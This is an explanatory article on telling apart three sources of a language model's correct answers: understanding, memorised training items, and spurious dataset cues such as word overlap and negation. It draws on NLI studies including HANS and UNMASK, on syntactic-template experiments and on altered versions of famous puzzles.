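# How to tell whether a language model's correct answer comes from meaning, memory or a spurious cue

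## Three causes of the same correct answer

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers often use one as a classifier, a system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. They write a prompt containing the item and the permitted labels, then take the label to which the model gives the highest probability. For example, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) ends each prompt with a request for one word, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and takes whichever has the highest log-probability. This procedure doesn't show how the model arrived at the label.

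Those labels belong to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one could be either. NLI looks like a test of understanding because a person has to know what a sentence means to judge what follows from it. The task's intended concept, the property its designers want to test, is whether one sentence follows from another, but a model can give the right label without responding to that property.

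### One item, three explanations

For the premise "He hammered the metal flat" and the hypothesis "The metal became flat", the correct label is entailment. The premise, from a test set in *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025), is an instance of a construction, a grammatical pattern that carries a meaning of its own. The verb "hammer" does not guarantee a flat result, since one can hammer metal and only dent it. That meaning comes from the pattern of subject, verb, object and adjective, which linguists call the resultative. It means that the action causes the object to enter the state the adjective describes. *Beyond Memorization* gives a clearer example in "The jackhammer pounded us deaf". The jackhammer did not pound us, yet English speakers understand that the pounding made us deaf.

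A model that has learned what the pattern means can apply it to the metal and answer correctly. Such a model shows semantic sensitivity, which means that its answer changes when the relevant meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

A model could also produce the same label because it memorised this item, or a close variant, during training. Hammering metal flat is a common textbook example of the resultative, so a model has had many opportunities to train on the sentence alongside an explanation of it. When test items or close variants appear in the training data, researchers call this contamination.

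The label could also come from word overlap, since three of the hypothesis's four words occur in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described how NLI models might learn the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The strict version of this rule doesn't cover the hammering item, because "became" is not in the premise, but a looser version that treats high overlap as entailment does. The rule also gives the right label when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

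Overlap is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in some data but does not make the label correct. It is a dataset artefact if it arose from how people wrote or collected the dataset, and a shortcut if a trained model relies on it.

### Why a high score does not separate them

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it in the training set of MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset. Always answering "entailment" on those examples would be right about 89% of the time. Test items created the same way are likely to have a similar imbalance, so a model that counts shared words and a model that understands the sentences can get similar scores. Adding more such items makes the score more precise but doesn't help identify its cause.

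Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from MNLI items. The hammering pair, for example, would become "He hammered the flat" and "The became flat". Every system that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance. They concluded that understanding a sentence pair is sufficient for a high MNLI score but not necessary.

### Causes as things one can change

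Separating the explanations requires a definition of "cause" that goes beyond correlation. The interventionist approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, fits the problem well. On this approach, a factor matters if changing it alone would change the outcome. A falling barometer is correlated with storms because low air pressure produces both, but turning the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Word overlap and entailment are similarly correlated in MNLI, and only an intervention shows which of them a model's answer depends on.

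In symbols, the effect of changing a factor X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B),

where "do" means that someone sets the value and does not merely observe it. For a classifier, Y can be the probability that the model gives to "entailment".

It is difficult to change only one thing at a time. Suppose a researcher replaces the hypothesis with "The metal became shiny" and the model stops answering "entailment". The meaning has changed, but so has the word overlap, because "shiny" is not in the premise. A better edit replaces "hammered" with "bought" in the premise. "He bought the metal flat" means the metal was already flat when he bought it, so "The metal became flat" no longer follows, but the premise and hypothesis still share the same words. Scivetti and colleagues use this contrast with "I bought the apples fresh". If the probability of "entailment"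 were 0.95 with "hammered" and 0.93 with "bought", the effect would be only 0.02, and the model's answer would barely depend on the difference that decides the correct label.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. The hammered/bought pair is almost minimal, but "bought the metal flat" is also a much rarer string of words, and the rarity might affect a model's answer. Test designers therefore vary the words and their positions. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of minimal pairs for constructions, includes versions in which the two participants swap positions, to detect models that rely on position rather than on who acted on whom.

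Researchers can intervene on a model's training data and internal components as well as its input features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities have studied these three with largely the same techniques, including perturbation, which involves changing something and measuring the effect on the output.

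- **The input.** A researcher edits the sentences and leaves the trained model alone.
- **The training data.** A researcher removes an example, trains the model again and compares the two models' answers. Doing this for every example takes one training run per example, which is why cheaper approximations exist.
- **The internal computation.** A researcher replaces activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the method, activation patching, with "The manager" and "The managers". One records a component's activation on the plural, inserts it while the model processes the singular, and measures how far the model shifts from "is" to "are".

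The three explanations do not correspond one to one with these three places. Everything a model can do, including any grasp of the resultative, depends in some way on its training data. Memorisation is the narrower claim that the answer depends on that data containing this item or a close variant.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows four interventions on the hammering item. A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording but not the correct answer, while a meaning-changing edit alters the correct answer with a small change in wording. The hypothesis is "The metal became flat" in every column except the one on unfamiliar words, where it is "My hair became smooth". Each row assumes that only one cause is acting.

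| Source of the answer | Meaning-preserving edit: "He pounded the metal until it was flat" | Meaning-changing edit: "He bought the metal flat" | Unfamiliar words: "I brushed my hair smooth" | Item and close variants removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Stays "entailment" | Changes, correctly | Correct | Little change, if other resultatives remain |
| Memorisation | May fail, more so as the wording moves away from the stored item | Stays "entailment" if the model still matches the stored item | No better than for any unseen item | Answer lost |
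| Word overlap | Stays "entailment", because the shared words remain | Stays "entailment", wrongly | Correct, because the overlap remains | Little change, if overlap still goes with entailment elsewhere |

No single intervention in the table distinguishes all three causes, so a researcher needs at least two kinds. Success with unfamiliar words is evidence against memorisation, but a model that relies on overlap also succeeds. The meaning-changing edit distinguishes use of meaning from reliance on overlap. It also distinguishes meaning from memorisation if the model still matches the edited input to the stored item. Removing training examples identifies memorisation.

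The wording of an edit also matters. "He beat the steel until it had no bumps left" roughly keeps the meaning but shares only "the" with the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap should fail on it, even though it would pass on the paraphrase in the table.

### When two causes are each enough

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient on their own, so removing one doesn't change the outcome. In a standard example from philosophy that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so by the one-at-a-time test neither throw caused the breakage.

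The same thing can happen with the hammering item. Suppose a model has both stored the item and learned the overlap shortcut. Each contributes 6 to a score s in favour of "entailment", everything else contributes −2, and the probability of "entailment" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Causes at work | Score | Probability of "entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored item and overlap | 10 | above 0.99 |
| Overlap only (item removed from training) | 4 | 0.98 |
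| Stored item only (overlap edited away) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |

If a researcher retrains the model without the item, the label stays the same. It also stays the same if the researcher edits out the overlap but the model still recognises the item. After either test, the researcher might conclude by elimination that the model understood the sentence, although meaning plays no part in this example. To detect the mistake, the researcher has to retrain without the item and edit out the overlap in the same test.

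Recording the score as well as the label helps, because each single removal lowers the score by 6 points. Mueller thinks causes in neural networks often add up in this way, which leaves each one detectable, and in 2024 knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. There were already known cases of preemption, in which one cause keeps a backup inactive until the first cause is removed. Testing every combination of causes would catch both, but the number of combinations doubles with each added candidate. A check that needs fewer tests is to insert a suspected cause where it was absent, for example by giving the model a new pair with high overlap and no entailment and seeing whether it answers "entailment".

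### Mixed causes, and recall as the right method

More than one of these causes can contribute to the same answer. A model's answer might depend partly on the meaning of "flat", partly on an incomplete memory of the sentence and partly on the shared words, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found such a mixture in mathematics, with partial memorisation alongside evidence that the models worked out answers internally before writing them down.

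Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found something similar in NLI, using newly written items that none of their eight language models could have seen. Every model answered at least 93% correctly on items written to avoid the best-known cues, so the models could draw the inference without those cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style, which still contained the cues. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may explain some of this difference, but a single model can evidently both draw the inference without the cues and use them when they are present.

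Recall is not always a fault either. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), cites an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the wording, so the question tests only whether someone remembers the term.

In NLI the same habit is an error, because the task is to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, not whether it is true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three models of that period on pairs such as the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis is true but does not follow from the premise. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times more likely to answer "entailment" wrongly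 when they had separately judged the hypothesis true. That judgement is only a stand-in for having read the statement in training, but the result does show stored knowledge overriding the premise.

Some tests don't show which cause produced a correct answer. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, most likely because they had learned the biology in training. This is acceptable if the test is meant to measure biomedical knowledge but a serious flaw if it is meant to measure reading.

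### How the 2026 guide divides the ground

Nwadike and colleagues sort correct answers by the kind of processing that produces them. They define memorisation as retrieving previously seen text almost word for word, which usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension relies on learned associations that still hold when the text is paraphrased. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which earlier results determine the next step and when to stop.

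The guide defines memorisation more narrowly than the causal sense that the hammering item illustrates. If a model can answer a paraphrased test item only because it saw the original in training, its answer counts as memorisation in the causal sense, but the guide would class it as comprehension.

The guide's category of comprehension is broader than semantic sensitivity. One example asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. That association may reflect meaning or be a spurious cue, and the category covers both. Reasoning is also distinct from semantic sensitivity, since recognising that hammered metal became flat doesn't take a long search.

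The guide's categories are more useful for describing degrees of contamination. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a test of reasoning can become a test of memorisation if the test items were in the training data. If the training data contained many questions of the same type but not the items themselves, it can become a test of comprehension. A model that has seen 10,000 similar school mathematics problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen three might have to work it out.

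## Surface cues that predict the label, and whether the model uses them

Many of the cues in NLI data come from the habits of the people who wrote it. To build SNLI, the 2015 Stanford dataset that MNLI later extended, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers who write many such sentences look for shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several of these shortcuts from the words most typical of each label.

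To write an entailed sentence, a worker can replace "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some". To write a neutral one, they can add a purpose that the caption doesn't mention. The easiest contradictions use "nobody" or "no", or say that the person in the photo is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have caused some of these habits. In their example, about two dogs running through a field, the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most typical of entailment.

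Hypothesis length and word overlap with the premise also predict the label. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, because 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

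An item can contain one of these cues and still be labelled correctly, as "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a field. The artefact is that some words appear more often under one label than under the others, which is hard to fix by deleting items. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed items and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance such words across the labels.

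### Answering without the premise

NLI labels the relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label. In 2018 two groups showed that it does much better. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the same way.

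Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and beat guessing on six. The largest gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses. The model gained nothing on SICK, where rules had generated the pairs and people only judged them. On SPR, which researchers had converted automatically from other annotations, it scored 86.6% against 65.4% for guessing and beat the best published system that used both sentences. SPR's hypotheses include "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges usually know what they are doing, so part of that score may come from general knowledge about the world, which Poliak and colleagues considered more defensible than a statistical quirk.

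*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of artefact in NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data also did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so different models may introduce similar artefacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top hypothesis-only signs of contradiction in SNLI.

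A hypothesis-only score measures how well a classifier can predict a dataset's labels from cues and general knowledge, without seeing the premise. A model that sees both sentences might ignore those cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. They may be right, but the hard items could also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label, and 72.7% is a high score without help from the obvious cues.

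### HANS: items on which the cue is wrong

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues used a more direct design. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), includes items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong label. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence rule is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The constituent rule is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". These two rules give the correct label for about 95% of the MNLI training items they apply to.

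For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns that could plausibly do, or undergo, any of the actions, so that a model couldn't find the answer from how likely a hypothesis sounded. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns, so that an unfamiliar verb couldn't explain a failure.

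BERT, a leading model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set after training on MNLI. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its scores were:

| Rule | Items on which the rule is right | Items on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right. People also find HANS difficult, with crowd workers averaging 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and the rest (77%), so they were evidently not following the rules that BERT's answers fit.

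Other work had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its errors mainly to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like items to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all six cells of the table. To test whether it had only learned the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates withheld from training. BERT did well on several of these but scored 0% on entailed passives, probably because the added data still contained non-entailed passives and BERT had learned a new shortcut, treating every passive as non-entailment.

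*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3, a far larger model, did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after both had trained on MNLI. Greater size alone apparently did not prevent reliance on shortcuts. The main limit of HANS is that somebody has to suspect a shortcut before writing templates to test for it.

### How to measure a cue

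The usual measure of how strongly a cue goes with a label is the odds ratio. Here is an invented dataset of 3,000 items:

| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis contains the word | 100 | 75 |
| Hypothesis does not contain it | 900 | 1,925 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The odds of finding the word in a contradiction are 100 to 900, or 0.111. In the other items they are 75 to 1,925, or 0.039. The odds ratio is

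(100/900) / (75/1,925) ≈ 2.85,

where a value of 1 would mean no association. Two further figures help in reading it. The cue's precision is the share of items with the word that are contradictions, here 100 of 175, or 57%, compared with 33% in the whole dataset. Its coverage is the share of contradictions that contain the word, here 10%. A rare cue can have a very high odds ratio and still affect few answers.

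The invented figure is close to a real one. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured an odds ratio of 2.86 between the contradiction label in MNLI and the presence of any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis, with 53% precision and 32% coverage. These numbers describe the dataset and don't show whether a model trained on it uses the cue.

### Correlation without sensitivity, and the reverse

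Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of restaurant reviews to show how little we can conclude from a correlation. Each review has three parts: a food, a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", and a description. The label is the sentiment, which by construction depends only on the linking phrase and the description.

Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each occur with probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is then positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, an odds ratio of 16. The food is strongly correlated with the label, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review never changes its sentiment. In a town that prefers sushi, α would be negative,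 and a classifier that had learned to associate pizza with positive reviews would do worse than guessing.

The reverse case needs only four kinds of review, all equally common:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza was not delicious | Negative |

"Not" occurs in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its odds ratio is 1. The odds ratio of "delicious" is also 1. A search for words correlated with the label would find neither word, even though adding or deleting "not" always reverses the sentiment.

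Eisenstein argues that deciding which correlations are a threat requires some knowledge of the task. "Pizza" and "amazing" can both correlate with praise, but only "amazing" expresses it, and that difference can't be found from statistics alone. Eisenstein was responding to a 2021 proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Under that proposal, "amazing" is as suspect as "pizza", and a dataset is clean only when everything balances as it does in the table, which almost never happens in real language.

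A cue can predict the correct label even if a trained model doesn't depend on it. One model trained on the pizza reviews could get every review right from the linking phrase and the description while ignoring the food, and another could rely mostly on the food. The odds ratio in the training data would be 16 for both, so you could tell them apart only by editing the input.

### From a correlated cue to a confirmed shortcut

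UNMASK automates that test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, in five steps.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives small batches of items without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item, such as whether the hypothesis contains one of the 21 negation words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description.
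2. A program runs every rule on 5,000 items. A rule survives if it goes with some label at an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and if the association is statistically significant both in the 70% of items used for discovery and again in the other 30%. From 625 proposals, this and the removal of duplicates left ten cues.
3. The researchers screen the trained model on items where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one. A model that uses negation words should answer "contradiction" too often when a negated hypothesis is in fact neutral or entailed.
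4. GPT-4o rewrites items so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code from the first step confirms that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without knowing what the label should be, and sends failures back for another attempt.
5. For each accepted edit, the researchers compute the shift in the model's probability for the label that the cue goes with:

Δp = p(label | edited item) − p(label | original item).

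They count a cue as confirmed if the average shift is a statistically significant fall of more than 3 percentage points. These edits preserve meaning, unlike those in contrast sets, which change the right answer.

The method confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For each model, it confirmed the same cues in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio | Mean shift in BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
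|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
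| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The two models trained on the same data, so the odds ratios cannot explain why three cues affected BERT and not RoBERTa. All ten cues passed the screening step for both models, so RoBERTa did answer "contradiction" too often when those three were present. But removing them made little difference, which suggests that RoBERTa was responding to something else in the same sentences. A researcher who stopped at the third step would have wrongly blamed the three cues for RoBERTa's errors.

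The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio, and it would be safer to call its use undecided than to conclude, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, that neither model used it. The test had only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation words, and by their own calculation a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as the 7.9 for negation words.

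For sentiment, the method confirmed none of its candidate cues. It found ten in each of two collections of film reviews, all words or phrases such as "excellent" or "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five cues in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and removing them moved BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the task is meant to measure. But BERT may well depend on sentiment words as a group even if no single set of them is necessary, which is the overdetermination problem again. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, and reviews in the collection with longer reviews average 231 words. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

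The confirmed cues were useful for retraining. In the best method for NLI, a small model that sees only the cues is trained alongside the main model, so that the main model learns less from items the cues already explain. Giving extra weight to uncommon combinations of cue and label strengthens the effect. BERT's overall score on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%, with little loss of accuracy on MNLI. However, BERT's accuracy on the subsequence items where the rule is wrong rose only from 1% to 19%. Retraining on the unconfirmed sentiment cues left accuracy on the film reviews almost unchanged.

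### How far to trust the edits

The argument depends entirely on edits that one language model writes and another approves. On 1,350 NLI items that researchers chose because people disagree about them, Qwen3-32B matched the majority human label 80.3% of the time. One human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label (45 of 50 for NLI and 49 of 50 for a second task, detecting toxic comments).

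Five failures in 50 matter here because the effects are small. The reviewer's doubtful cases included edits that softened "never" to "rarely", which moves a contradiction toward neutral. A model that understood the new sentence would lower its probability for "contradiction". If 10% of edits did this and each lowered that probability by 50 points, the average would fall by 5 points without any shortcut, which is above the threshold of 3. Such errors are less likely to explain the overlap results, at 11 to 15 points, than the contradiction results. It is somewhat reassuring that the same edits moved RoBERTa by less than 3 points on three of the contradiction cues.

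Other flaws can make the measured shift overstate or understate a cue's effect. When an item contains several cues, the edit removes them together, so the shift is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. An edit can also pass the code's check without really removing the cue. In one published example, the edit changes a hypothesis saying no one knows how to build pagodas into one saying temples "cannot" take that form. The rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as gone. If BERT responds to negation in general, this makes the measured shift too small.

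The procedure also can't determine on its own which cues are spurious. On toxic comments it confirmed all ten cues, and the largest shift, about 66 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults often do make a comment toxic, whereas mentions of race or religion, which were also on the list, clearly shouldn't. Telling the two apart requires knowing the task, as Eisenstein argues. The pipeline was still practical, since retraining with its cues raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with groups labelled by hand.

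### Sentence patterns that go with a subject

A cue can be a grammatical pattern as well as a word. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follows the same template but is meaningless, and a model may still answer "France".

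To see whether models learn such a link, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or who directed a film, and gave each type of fact its own template. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these examples and then varied the prompts. The prompts about Paris in the table only illustrate each condition. The scores are for the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters. The first score is with the template paired with that type of fact in training, and the second is with a template from another type.

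| Condition | Illustration | Same template type | Other template type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The nonsense question is not typical, since nonsense prompts got the trained answer only 13% to 24% of the time across the three model sizes. The antonym row is stronger evidence. Reversing a prompt's meaning while keeping its grammatical structure barely lowered the score, whereas changing the structure lowered it by 54 points, even with equally neutral wording. Simply memorising the pair "Paris, France" would not produce that drop, because the pair is the same in both columns.

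The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat grammatical structure as a cue for subject matter, and that this cue can then outweigh the words, but not how often ordinary training data teaches this. The researchers deliberately wrote neutral prompts, like "X has an association with Y", so that no word would reveal the type of fact. That often left the template as the only sign of whether the model should give, say, a person's birthplace or occupation, so using it was the right way to do the training task.

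Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, using prompts from a public instruction-tuning collection. On a sentiment task with synonym prompts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on others, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it. That definition makes some drop inevitable for any model whose answers vary with wording, whatever the cause. On familiar templates, OLMo-2 also scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with nonsense, which under the researchers' own scheme looks more like dependence on particular words than on grammar. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that model trained on these prompts. They did not test reasoning models.

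### Which of two confounded features a model learns

In MNLI the overlap cue is right most of the time, but a model could learn from the exceptions not to rely on it. One set of experiments used training data with no such exceptions. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two unnamed classes. For example, all passages in one class were Spanish and contained code, while all those in the other were English prose, so either language or the presence of code was enough to sort the training data perfectly. When tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, where the two features give opposite answers, the model sorted by language.

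The researcher repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that a single number per feature, its strength, predicts most outcomes. If the strengths of features A and B are s_A and s_B, then the model's average log-odds in favour of A on the conflicting passages are roughly

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Chess ratings also predict a winner from the difference between two strengths. With made-up strengths of 9 for language and 4 for code, the difference of 5 would give the answer that fits the language a probability of about 0.99. When one pair was left out, strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted its winner 92% of the time. Linear probes, which read features from a model's activations, also pick up confounds but rank them differently.

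The language of the text and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. When the training passages that contained lies were also the ones written with "I" or "we", the model learned to sort by pronoun. It then labeled an impersonal passage truthful, even though every sentence in it was false. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward using it. When features were similar in strength, the outcome was unstable. Some runs gave every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. An AI system did most of this work under human direction, and the researcher estimated a chance of about 80% that the overall account is right.

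Adding exceptions to the training data also helped, and the benefit depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Of the 392,702 items in MNLI's training set, 261 contradict the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues noted that 133 of these have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, which is to label such pairs as contradictions. That leaves 128 exceptions that the second shortcut doesn't cover.

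## Altered versions of familiar questions

The UNMASK edits didn't change the right answer. A counterfactual test changes the question's meaning so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

Two projects introduced the method to language research in 2020. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews by changing only what they had to, and to edit NLI items in the same way. Adding the edited items to a training set gives counterfactually augmented data. If each positive pizza review in Eisenstein's example is paired with a negative version about the same pizza, "pizza" occurs equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either. Classifiers trained only on the original items did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both did well on both.

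Gardner and colleagues tested models on edited versions of test items from ten datasets. Experts on each dataset made small changes to the items, usually ones that changed the label. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Models did worse on the edited items, by up to 25% on some datasets.

Many later tests start from famous puzzles, which probably appear many times in a model's training data along with their answers. If memorisation affects the model's answers anywhere, it should do so here.

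### Scoring pairs

Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members right. For example, suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs like "He hammered the metal flat" and "He bought the metal flat", each with the hypothesis "The metal became flat". If it responds to the meaning in 50 pairs, relies on a stored label in 40, and gets both members wrong in the other 10, its consistency is 50%.

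| Pairs | Source of the answer | Original | Altered | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Meaning | Right | Right | Yes |
| 40 | Stored label | Right | Wrong | No |
| 10 | Something else | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The model scores 90% on the originals, but its consistency is only 50%. In general, if accuracy is a on the originals and b on the altered items, consistency C must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ C ≤ min(a, b).

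When a model gets nearly every original right, C is therefore almost the same as b and adds little. C is more useful when the two accuracies are similar. For example, a model that always answers "entailment" gets one member of each hammered/bought pair right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing between two labels, but its consistency is zero, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A consistency of 50% doesn't show why the model failed on the other pairs. A model that responds to meaning throughout could get the same scores if the "bought" sentences were harder.

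### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different answers. They tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in versions released between October 2024 and May 2025, and five open models. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting 59.7% of the variants right, while GPT-4o got 29.5%. The open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but gives no figure.

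One variant shows recall especially clearly. In the familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must have starved. The variant changes three years to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still chose the lions and explained that the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone, which fits only the original riddle.

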